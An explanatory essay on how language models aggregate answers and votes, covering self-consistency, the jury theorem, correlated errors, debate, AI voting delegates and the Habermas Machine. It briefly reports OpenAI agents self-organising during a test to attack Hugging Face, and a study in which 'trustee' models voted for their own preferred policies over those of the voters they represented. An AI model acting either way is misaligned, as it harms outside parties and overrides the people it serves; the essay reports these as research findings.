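The simplest version needs only one model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may reason differently and reach a different answer each time someone asks it the same question. A program can therefore ask ten times, ignore the reasoning and return the most common answer. If six runs give 42, three give 48 and one gives 36, it returns 42. The ten runs are voters under plurality rule. Wang and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 under the name self-consistency.

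### Single leaders and plurality votes

Developers can also give several copies of a model different roles, or combine different models, and let them exchange messages before the group decides. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) reviewed 52 such systems. In 23 of them, a single agent (or, in one case, a small group of agents) made the final decision, under names such as "judge", "commander" or "planner". Thirteen used plurality, which the paper defines broadly enough to include unanimous consensus. One picked the option with the highest total value, and the other 15 made no group decision, left the decision to people or did not specify a method. None used Borda or another rule that takes full rankings.

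Zhao and colleagues then tested whether such rules would do better. Ten copies of the same model each ranked the answers to multiple-choice questions, and a program applied different rules to the same rankings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each. The ranked pairs rule always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one.

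| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 1.5 110B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy picked at random | 75.6 | 60.8 | 45.0 | 72.8 |
| A leader that sees the others' ballots | 82.1 | 64.7 | 36.5 | 73.0 |
| Plurality | 82.5 | 65.9 | 45.9 | 72.9 |
| Borda | 81.9 | 65.6 | 46.3 | 72.7 |
| Ranked pairs | 81.9 | 65.6 | 46.0 | 72.9 |

Voting helped the two GPT models by about five to seven points and made almost no difference to Qwen. The choice of rule mattered less. On each of the three sets of questions, the rules that use rankings differed by at most 2.3 points for the same model.

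This is what one would expect from copies of a single model. In the Moral Machine system, the voting rules agreed because every ballot came from one set of preferences with random variation, and ten copies of GPT-4 are similar. Zhao and colleagues did not mix different models, and the choice of rule could matter more in a group whose members disagree systematically. Some models also had trouble filling in a ballot. There were only 1,946 of the 5,700 MMLU questions on which all ten copies of Llama 3 8B gave complete rankings, and only those went to a vote.

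Three voters were usually enough to outperform a single copy. Voting also protected the group against faulty members, whereas a group with a leader failed as soon as the leader did. When Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the ten voters with ones that voted at random, most voting rules continued to work well until four had been replaced.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical explanation for these gains is much older than computers. Condorcet's jury theorem, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it, has the following conditions:

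- There are two options, one of which is correct.
- An odd number of voters each pick one option, and the majority decides.
- Every voter has the same probability, p, of being right, and p is greater than one half.
- The voters decide independently, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely.

Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1. For n voters, it is

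P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

where the sum covers every k that forms a majority, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Suppose there are five voters, each right 70 per cent of the time. The probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309. For exactly four it is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and for all five it is 0.7⁵ = 0.168. The majority is therefore right 83.7 per cent of the time. With eleven such voters, the figure is 92.2 per cent.

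If each voter is right less than half the time, majority voting lowers accuracy. Five voters who are each right 40 per cent of the time produce a correct majority only 31.7 per cent of the time. Asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer therefore makes it less accurate on the kinds of question it usually gets wrong.

The size of the majority also matters. According to a formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^d). For five independent voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time, this gives:

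| Split | How often it occurs | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 98.6% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 92.7% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70.0% |

A 3–2 result is no more reliable than a single voter's answer. If a program answered only when at least four voters agreed, and passed the other questions to a person, it would answer 56 per cent of the questions and get 94.5 per cent of those right. A program that reports only the winning answer discards the information in the split.

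When a question has more than two options, as exam questions often do, the correct answer can win without an absolute majority. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved a version of the theorem for this case. It requires only that each voter be more likely to give the correct answer than any other. If voters choose the correct answer 40 per cent of the time and each of three wrong answers 20 per cent of the time, a large enough group will almost always be right. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), published in *Q&A*, the philosopher Christian List described a human example. In the 1990s, Nicholas Miller of the University of Maryland marked the exam of an imaginary student who always gave the most common answer in the class. This student scored much higher than the class average.

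### Shared mistakes

Independence is the condition that language models are most likely to violate. Suppose five voters are each right 70 per cent of the time. Half the time they all give the same copied answer, and otherwise they decide independently. The majority is right 76.8 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.837). Adding voters helps only when they decide independently, so the majority cannot be right more than 85 per cent of the time, however many voters there are (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1).

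The same thing can happen without copying if some questions mislead most voters. Suppose each voter is right 90 per cent of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10 per cent of the time on the rest. Each voter's average accuracy is still 70 per cent, but the majority gets almost all the misleading questions wrong. A majority vote of five would be right 74.6 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of a million 75 per cent. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, in a very large group, the majority's error rate equals the share of situations in which an individual voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

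*Odds Law* also converts correlation into an effective number of voters, n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between any two voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. However, the formula describes how much the vote share varies, which does not determine how often the majority is right. In the copying example, the correlation is 0.5, so even an unlimited group counts as only two independent voters. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number to approximate a majority's accuracy, which would give 73 per cent for the unlimited group instead of the true 85 per cent. The effective number is a useful reminder not to trust a panel because it is large, but a developer who wants to know the panel's accuracy should test it on questions with known answers.

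Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often real models make the same mistakes. They used hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
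|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

This matters for a plurality vote because scattered mistakes are fairly harmless. If two of five models are right, the right answer wins when the other three each give a different wrong answer, but loses when those three agree on the same one.

Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did models of similar size or with the same basic design. But accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. A panel of the best models from several companies may therefore be less varied than the list of names suggests. In one case, models from Google and Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection.

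Some of this agreement may have causes other than similar training. A well-designed wrong answer tempts people too, and an error in the answer key would make models that answered correctly appear to share a mistake. Answer-key errors would affect the results of the strongest models most, because those models make few other mistakes. Tempting wrong answers would harm a real vote whatever makes them tempting, but answer-key errors would not.

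### Panels that judge other work

Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company as the judge.

A panel of judges is the obvious remedy, but its members may make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested this on 1,000 items, each with one correct label out of three. It measured how often each judge confused one label with another, then used these error rates to simulate judges who voted independently, allowing for some items being harder than others. If the real panel is less accurate than the simulated one, the difference comes from shared mistakes that difficulty doesn't explain. The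 nine judges were worth about two independent votes, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.44 under the formula from *Odds Law*.

Shared mistakes also affect how many votes a panel should require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studied votes from 28 models on four tasks, and allowed the rate of shared mistakes to differ between good and bad cases. Suppose five models review changes to a computer program, and each approves 90 per cent of good changes and 30 per cent of bad ones. The table compares independent reviewers with reviewers that all copy one opinion on half of the bad changes.

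| Approvals required | Good changes rejected | Bad changes accepted, independent reviewers | Bad changes accepted, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 16.3% | 23.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 41.0% | 0.2% | 15.1% |

Requiring unanimity from independent reviewers blocks all but about one in 400 bad changes, which could justify rejecting many good ones. When reviewers copy one another, the same rule rejects just as many good changes but lets through 15 per cent of the bad ones, far more than a developer who assumed independence would expect.

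A vote can still be useful when all the voters share a model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers to identify members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. All three relied on the same model but received different input, so they made different mistakes. Their majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any of the three alone. Giving voters different input may thus be a cheaper way to make them more independent than buying access to more models.

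Making a model's answers more random is a less reliable way to get variety. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) used models in place of human voters and found that adjusting their randomness involved a trade-off between diverse preferences and a good match with people's choices. The jury theorem suggests a similar risk for factual questions, because random mistakes make each voter less accurate as well as less correlated with the others.

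### Debate before the vote

A developer can let the agents debate instead of keeping them apart. In a typical debate, each agent answers alone, reads the other agents' answers and then answers again, for two or more rounds. Developers hope that agents will correct their mistakes when they read a better answer. But debate takes more computation than a vote and makes the agents less independent.

To separate the two effects, Choi and colleagues compared debates among five copies of a small model with a simple vote on the copies' first answers. They tried three forms of debate, each at three lengths, on seven sets of questions. The table shows the average accuracy.

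| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debate set-ups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Longer debates tended to do worse. When every Qwen agent read all the others' responses, accuracy fell from 73.8 per cent after two rounds to 70.5 per cent after five. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of decision methods in which extra rounds also lowered performance.

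They explain the result with a model in which an agent treats every answer it reads as one more piece of evidence. Suppose an agent's belief is equivalent to seven votes for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 70 per cent of the time. It then reads five answers, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, which on average add 3.5 votes for the right answer and 1.5 for the wrong one. The belief is now 10.5 to 4.5, still 70 per cent. A single debate can strengthen either answer, but the average stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

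The model also suggests why a group should not talk until everyone agrees. If five agents reach full agreement and each still has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the group is right 70 per cent of the time. An immediate vote, while they were still independent, would have been right 83.7 per cent of the time. Consensus is nevertheless a common way to end a debate, accounting for 20.6 per cent in the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), compared with 13.4 per cent for a judge who weighs the arguments.

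This explanation's main weakness is that it ignores the quality of the arguments. A correct proof is often easier to recognise than to find, so an agent may be more likely to change its mind after reading a correct proof than a flawed one. Debate would then raise the average. Choi and colleagues showed how much this could help by preventing agents from abandoning correct answers. Accuracy with Qwen rose to between 82 and 84 per cent, but this method requires knowing the correct answers in advance. They also tried two practical versions. In one, agents kept an answer that matched the majority's, and in the other, they sometimes switched to the majority's answer. Both improved on ordinary debate, but their averages of 74 to 76 per cent were slightly below that of a vote without debate.

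The results also differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. On arithmetic, a vote among Qwen agents was right 99 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 67 per cent after three rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' answers. A single agent scored 81 per cent, so the debate must have made the answers worse, which the martingale model doesn't predict. Debate did better than voting on questions about professional medicine, where the best debate among agents given roles such as doctor and psychologist reached 84.2 per cent, compared with 82.4 per cent for a vote.

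With a larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, voting and the best debates did almost equally well on two sets of questions. All of these models are weak by the standards of 2026, and stronger ones may be better at telling a good argument from a bad one. Until someone shows this, a vote on the agents' first answers is the sensible default, and debate is worth the extra computation only if it does better than voting on the task at hand.

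### Conformity

Systems with a leader face a related problem, because the leader has to decide how far to trust the other agents. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested a "representative agent" that reads its peers' opinions and makes the final decision. They varied the number of adversaries among the peers, how capable the peers were compared with the representative, and the length and style of the arguments.

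The representative became less accurate when it faced more adversaries, more capable peers or longer arguments. Arguments that stressed credibility or logic could also sway it, depending on the context. Ko and colleagues compare these effects with the psychological biases people show in groups.

Some of this is rational. The jury theorem implies that if five independent agents disagree with a sixth of the same ability, the sixth should usually give way, and deferring to a more capable peer makes sense for the same reason. The leader's mistake is to treat adversaries, or copies with the same blind spot, as independent. Being swayed by an argument's length is harder to defend, since length alone doesn't make an argument more likely to be true.

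Zhao and colleagues had measured this influence by giving a leader random ballots presented as other agents' votes. GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU fell from 60.8 to 36.9 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4's fell only from 75.6 to 70.9 per cent, so it relied less on the ballots. Counting the random ballots would have been no better than guessing, so a leader that can ignore bad ballots has an advantage when most voters are faulty. But with genuine ballots, the GPT-4 leader did no better than a plurality count and required an extra call to the model.

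A developer can avoid some of these problems by recording each agent's answer before it sees the other agents' answers. The program can then count these first answers, and people can check whether the discussion changed the result. This does not correct mistakes that the agents shared from the start.

### Conventions without a vote

Groups of models can also settle on a common choice without being given a voting rule. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ashery and colleagues (2025), including Baronchelli, had groups of language-model agents play a naming game. Each agent earned a reward if it picked the same name as its partner. The groups arrived at shared conventions without being told to. A group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference on its own.

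A calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose 100 agents choose between two names, A and B. An agent with no experience is equally likely to pick either. After a failed match, agents that picked B switch 60 per cent of the time and agents that picked A switch 40 per cent of the time. If the group starts evenly divided and pairs up at random, about 25 of the 50 pairs will fail to match. About 15 agents then switch from B to A and 10 switch from A to B, so A leads by 55 to 45. The same imbalance favours A in every later round until almost everyone uses it. Testing each agent once, without any history, would reveal no preference.

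Such a convention resembles the result of a vote, but it has no ballots to recount and no rule that someone chose and could change. Baronchelli is more concerned about agents that bargain for different owners. Even if each owner authorised every deal their agent made, nobody authorised the standard terms that emerge from thousands of deals. He cites experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. He also cites experiments that found the same with language models, where small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how far prices rose.

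Agents can also coordinate more deliberately. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents organised itself during a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. List's work on group agency can help distinguish such cases from mere conventions. In the interview with Franklin and Rachman, he says that any agent, including a group, must represent its environment in some way, have goals, and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. A company can meet all three conditions, but a crowd moving through a public square does not, even if it forms patterns that nobody planned.

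By this standard, the groups in the naming game are closer to the crowd. Each agent pursues its own reward, and the shared name is a by-product that the group does nothing to defend or promote. A group of agents that kept common records, divided up tasks and replaced members that failed would more plausibly count as an agent itself. Developers can find an unplanned convention by running many agents together and seeing what the group settles on, but to find a group with goals of its own, they also need to see what it does when someone obstructs it.

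## Software that votes for an absent person

An AI delegate's ballot is right if the person it represents would have cast the same one. This is harder to check than language models' votes on exam questions, which can be compared with an answer key. The people who most need a delegate are those who don't vote, so they leave no ballots to compare with the delegate's.

### From a profile to a ballot

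In *Augmented Democracy*, César Hidalgo proposed that every citizen could have a "digital twin", a program that predicts how its owner would vote on each bill before parliament. He traces his version of the idea to a conversation in Santiago de Chile in January 2018. Owners would answer questionnaires, correct wrong predictions and, if they wished, share data such as what they read and buy. They would choose the prediction algorithm from an open market and could switch at any time. Hidalgo wanted unofficial, non-binding trials. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, goes further and would let such agents vote on legislation, though owners could step in at any time.

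Both proposals differ from electing a single AI politician, an option voters have had several times. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) mentions an "AI Mayor" who ran in Tama City, near Tokyo, and received 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022.

An AI delegate gets from information about a person to a ballot in four steps:

1. It collects evidence. Survey answers show what people say they care about, past votes show what they chose, and a conversation lets the program ask about anything unclear.
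2. It turns the evidence into a model of the person. The simplest way is to put a written profile into a language model's instructions, for example that the voter is a student from the north of Zurich who strongly favours transport projects and doesn't mind what they cost. A developer can also retrain the model on earlier choices, or estimate how much weight the person gives to cost, location and so on.
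3. It applies this model to the options on the ballot.
4. It converts the result into a valid ballot. This can go wrong even when the prediction is good. When Yang and colleagues told Llama 2 to distribute ten points among projects, it often gave out more than ten.

### Predicting choices between policies

Gudiño and colleagues used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website called Brazucracia, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 proposals by the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers retrained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. They then gave each model the age, sex, education, location and political orientation of people from the other half and had it predict their choices.

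Llama 2 7B was right 76.7 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 70.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the language models also beat a more demanding baseline, a rule that assumes left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models were still right 65 to 77 per cent of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule can't make a prediction.

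However, these models were not yet personal delegates, because they had no information about the tested person's own choices. Two left-wing men of the same age, education and city would get identical ballots. The predictions were also more accurate for left-wing and college-educated participants. In some cases, swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's answer more than 30 per cent of the time.

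The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted, though the group was 267 volunteers who were not a representative sample of Brazilians. Gudiño and colleagues measured how often participants chose each proposal when it appeared in a pair. The choices of a random 5 per cent of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in these rates across proposals. Adding predictions for a fifth of the other participants raised this to about 75 per cent. With a 25 per cent sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. A later chapter based on the study, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), covers the same six models, all far weaker than current ones.

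### The Aarau budget test

Choosing between two policies is easier than filling in a long ballot. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras tested language models on both tasks in *Generative AI voting* (2024). They used survey data from three US national elections and from a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents decided how to spend part of the city's budget. They wrote a profile of each voter from survey answers and had the models vote as that person. They collected the models' votes in 2023 and 2025, and the journal version appeared in February 2026.

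The study covers 363 simulated elections and more than 50,000 AI voters. Majumdar and colleagues counted each combination of data, model, profile, ballot format and counting rule as a separate election, so the same residents appear many times.

The researchers compared two ballots by measuring how often the AI ballot ordered a pair of options the same way as the human ballot, counting only pairs that the human had clearly ordered. For example, if a resident gives three projects 4, 2 and 1 points and the AI delegate gives them 5, 0 and 3, both put the first project above the other two, but the delegate reverses those two, so the match is two out of three. The table shows the average match between individual ballots.

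| Vote | Voters | Options | Individual match |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national elections | 17,010 | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau, hypothetical vote in a survey | 3,314 | 5 | 28.0% |
| Aarau, actual vote | 505 | 33 | 5.7% |

The measure behind the last figure is strict when there are many options. If a resident supports three of 33 projects and a program picks three at random, the expected match is 8.5 per cent. If both pick only one project, it is 3 per cent. Since 5.7 per cent is an average over several ballot formats, the delegates may have done no better than guessing. In the US elections, guessing would have matched only half the votes.

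Omitting the kinds of projects a resident preferred from the profile reduced the match by 18.1 per cent, while omitting political interests reduced it by only 3.5 per cent. The language models were less consistent than people when the ballot format changed. Human choices agreed across formats 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 71 to 76 per cent for four of the language models.

Majumdar and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 8B. Newer models might do better, but the main problem may be that a survey doesn't contain enough information to predict which of 33 projects someone will pick. A small neural network trained on the same personal information did only slightly better than the language models, by 1.7 per cent on individual ballots and 2.9 per cent on group results.

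### The method of equal shares

The group results matched much better than the individual ballots, especially under rules that give each part of the electorate a proportional say. Aarau used one of these rules, the method of equal shares. It divides the budget equally among the voters, who can pay only for projects they support. The count starts with the projects that have the most votes, and a project wins if its supporters have enough money left to pay for it.

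Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100.

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | Voters 1 to 6 |
| Y | 40 | Voters 1 to 6 |
| Z | 30 | Voters 7 to 10 |

If the city funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, it funds X and Y. Voters 1 to 6 get everything they asked for, and the other four get nothing.

Under equal shares, each voter has 10 to spend. X and Y are tied with six votes each. If the tie-break favours X, its six supporters pay 10 each and have nothing left for Y. The four supporters of Z have 40 between them and pay 7.5 each, so the city funds X and Z for 90 and has 10 left over. If the tie-break favours Y, its supporters have only 20 left between them, which is too little for X, so the city funds Y and Z, and the minority gets a project in both cases.

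In the Aarau data, human and AI ballots gave group results that matched 69.9 per cent on average under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method. Majumdar and colleagues report that this match was 31.6 per cent higher than when the city funded the most popular projects first. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which makes some overlap more likely. When the researchers compared the same number of winners under both methods, the advantage fell to 22.8 per cent.

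### When individual errors cancel out

A group result can be right even if many of the ballots are wrong. Suppose all ten voters in the example use delegates. The delegates cast ballots for X and Y on behalf of two voters who support Z, and ballots for Z on behalf of two voters who support X and Y. Four of the ten ballots are wrong, but X and Y still have six votes and Z still has four, so the city funds the same projects.

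Now suppose only two ballots are wrong, but both record a supporter of Z as a supporter of X and Y. The two remaining supporters of Z have only 20 together, so Z fails. X has eight supporters, who pay 7.5 each and can't afford Y with the 20 they have left. The city funds only X, so two errors in the same direction do more damage than the four that cancelled out.

The voting rule can also make results stable. Cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares, so many of them win regardless of who votes. When Majumdar and colleagues removed 80 per cent of the Aarau voters and added no delegates, 84 per cent of the winning projects still won. A close match between the delegates' result and the full electorate's is therefore weak evidence that the delegates understood the people they voted for. Such a match is still useful to a city that mainly wants to know which projects to build, but less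 useful to a resident whose share of the money went to a project she opposed.

A language model that votes for many people tends to make errors in the same direction. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Llama 2 with 180 students who had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 projects in Zurich. Without personal profiles, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport, especially cycling projects, and Llama 2 favoured projects for children. The students shared neither preference. A city that used GPT-4 without profiles to vote for everyone who stayed at home would shift money to cycling projects, however many people the model represented.

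Profiles brought GPT-4's votes closer to the students' own, but not close enough. When each voter had to choose five projects, the average overlap between GPT-4's choices and the student's rose from 0.18 without a profile to 0.30 with one, where 1 means identical choices. An overlap of 0.30 corresponds to sharing about 2.3 of the five projects. The group's ranking of projects also came closer to the students', with agreement rising from 0.39 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

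The profiles also caused a new error, because GPT-4 stuck too closely to the interests listed in them. The students gave only about half their votes to projects in their own district or favourite category. They may have been thinking of other people or have liked a particular project elsewhere, and a questionnaire about personal interests doesn't capture either reason.

GPT-4 also tended to approve fewer projects than the students did, with a median of five compared with ten. Reversing the order of the list changed both models' collective rankings. Each ballot came with a convincing explanation, so an owner who checked only their own delegate's reasons could not have noticed this effect.

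### Standing in for people who don't vote

Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether delegates could repair the effects of low turnout. They used survey answers to identify three overlapping groups of residents who seemed likely to abstain: 36.1 per cent had low digital skills, 48.3 per cent had little interest in politics and 27.4 per cent distrusted institutions. They removed ballots from one group at a time, replaced some or all of them with AI ballots, and measured how much of the original result this restored. For example, if the match with the full result falls to 80 per cent without the absentees and rises to 90 per cent with delegates, the delegates have recovered half of the loss.

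Under equal shares, delegates achieved a higher recovery for these groups than for randomly chosen absentees: up to 50 per cent higher for people with little political interest, 40 per cent for those with low digital skills and 25 per cent for those who distrusted institutions.

The main weakness is that all these "absentees" had voted. The researchers needed their ballots to check the results and their survey answers to write the profiles. Aarau sent its first survey to all citizens, but only 3,592 people responded, and just 252 voted and completed both surveys. Someone who ignores the letter, the vote and the second survey gives a delegate almost no information, and may differ from a voter who merely says that politics is boring.

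Past votes are a better source when the same people decide repeatedly, as a committee does. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) studied rules that give more influence to voters who lost earlier rounds. Absence can distort such rules. Under one of them, every voter gains one unit of weight per round, and those who approved the winning option together lose as many units as there are voters. If ten of 20 voters approved the winner, each of the ten loses two units, for a net loss of one. If the program treats absent voters as approving nothing, they gain a unit every round. A member who starts with a weight of 1 and misses five meetings returns with a weight of 6.

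Shah and colleagues replaced absent voters with delegates that learned from their earlier approvals. Each delegate estimated how much its voter cared about features such as cost and feasibility, then approved every option with a high enough weighted total. In simulations with 20 voters and 50 rounds, the delegates kept the results about as fair as full turnout until voters were absent more than half the time. After that, the delegates had too few past votes to learn from. The paper describes the results with delegates as not significantly different from full turnout in one place and as better in another. The first claim is easier to believe, since the delegates only imitated the voters they replaced.

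These simulated voters were unusually easy to imitate because they decided using the same kind of weighted total as the delegates, and their priorities never changed. A real committee member might change her mind if she went to the meeting herself and heard a colleague's argument.

### Delegate or trustee

So far, the aim has been for software to vote as the absent person would. Political theorists call a representative who does this a delegate, as opposed to a trustee, who acts on their own judgement of what is best for the people they represent. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them.

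Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles with four language models and 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", and a program chose the better option. In one version, the model gave each outcome a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the program combined the scores like this:

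U = Σ αᵗ u(t)

Here u(t) is the score for period t, numbered from 0 to 5, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the future matters. Suppose "yes" scores 40 in the first period and 70 in each of the other five, while "no" always scores 60. With α at 1, all periods count equally and "yes" wins by 390 to 360. With α at 0.5, "no" wins by 118 to 108. Changing α can therefore change the ballot even if the voter's opinions and the policy's predicted effects stay the same.

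Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning a voter. The table shows how often the votes matched that view on policies where experts disagree.

| Model | As a delegate | As a trustee with a long-term focus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The shift was much larger for Republicans than for Democrats. Agreement with the model's view rose from 19 to 62 per cent among the Republican profiles and fell from 92 to 86 per cent among the Democratic ones. If a Republican asked such a system to look after her long-term interests, it would often vote for policies she opposed.

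Trustees did move closer to expert opinion on five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. But the models' views on these subjects already matched the experts', so the shift could reflect better judgement or the same pull towards the model's opinion. The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask them whether they approved of the result.

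When someone asks software to vote on their behalf, the safer default is to copy the vote they would cast. If the software predicts that its owner would vote "no" but there are good reasons to vote "yes", it can present those reasons as advice. The owner can then reject them, which would be impossible if the software had already voted "yes".

### Whether a vote can be delegated to software

The best argument for AI delegates is that people have too little time to take part in many decisions. Hidalgo points to Decide Madrid, a website where residents helped allocate 30 million euros in one round, yet only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. Better voting websites don't solve this problem, because someone who spent ten minutes on each of 200 questions a year would still need more than 33 hours. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) adds that poorer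 people often vote less, so giving everyone a delegate could make participation more equal. That depends on the delegates working equally well for everyone, and those in the Brazilian study were less accurate for people without a college education.

Even if every prediction were correct, one could object that voting is something a person does, and predicting an action isn't the same as doing it. For example, if a friend correctly predicts that Ana will accept a job, Ana still hasn't accepted it. On this view, a ballot Ana has never seen isn't hers, and counting it as hers gives the result support that nobody expressed.

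Defenders of AI delegates can reply that people already let others act for them. Lavi compares an AI delegate to a lawyer hired for expert knowledge, and voters leave most decisions to members of parliament. But a member of parliament votes in their own name and has to defend the vote at the next election. The comparison between software and a human representative works better if Ana has given instructions. If she tells her delegate to support the cheapest safe flood barrier, she has made the decision and the software carries it out. Her only decision is to switch the software on if it then infers her position on abortion from what she reads and buys.

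Some people choose not to vote. Majumdar and colleagues write that they don't advocate replacing these people, and limit their case to those who want to take part but face obstacles. No one can tell from a missing ballot which group a person belongs to, so delegates would have to be voluntary. That would respect the choice to abstain, but it weakens the claim that delegates would raise turnout, since people who distrust institutions seem unlikely to sign up for an official voting program.

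Another worry is that people may stop forming political opinions. AI Frontiers argues that preferences develop through education, discussion and debate, and that people who leave these to software could lose their own convictions. Hidalgo hopes for the opposite, and suggests that a newspaper could start a debate by publishing how a "congress of avatars" would vote on a bill. This is plausible while the votes aren't binding, because readers still have something to decide, but less so once the delegates' votes count and their owners no longer need to take part. The experiments described here can't settle the matter because none of them had people use a delegate over time.

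Delegates also make secret ballots harder to protect, since a program that can predict someone's vote is worth stealing or demanding to see. Lavi replies that armies and banks manage to protect sensitive data, and that people now care less about political privacy. But unlike stolen money, which a bank can refund, a vote can't be made secret again once it is exposed. People who post their opinions online may care less about privacy, but secrecy mainly protects those who can't safely do so, such as an employee whose boss wants to know how she voted.

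Having owners confirm their ballots would address many of these objections. The delegate would draft the ballot and flag uncertain answers for the owner to settle. If it flagged 50 of the 200 questions, Ana would need about eight hours instead of 33, plus time to review the rest. The ballot would be hers in the ordinary sense, provided she read it. The objections would still apply to people who approve drafts without reading them, which is tempting when the ballot is long.

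AI Frontiers suggests that owners could learn how far to trust a delegate by letting it guess their answers and correcting its mistakes. This takes a lot of checking. If a delegate gets 18 of 20 test questions right, its true accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent. And a test on parks and cycle paths would give owners little idea of how the delegate would vote on a new subject, such as whether to close the local hospital.

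## Language models that write the group's decision

A group needs a set of options before it can vote, and a language model can write those options from the members' own views. Suppose a residents' association wants to write to the council about traffic but hasn't worked out what the letter could say. Each member can explain their view in a paragraph, and the model can turn these paragraphs into several draft letters. The association can then choose between the drafts using the members' rankings, either real or predicted.

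### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system of this kind in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spends about 15 minutes on these steps:

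1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model writes a number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the statements that the group will see.
5. The people rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
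6. Each person writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the group ranks those too.
7. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

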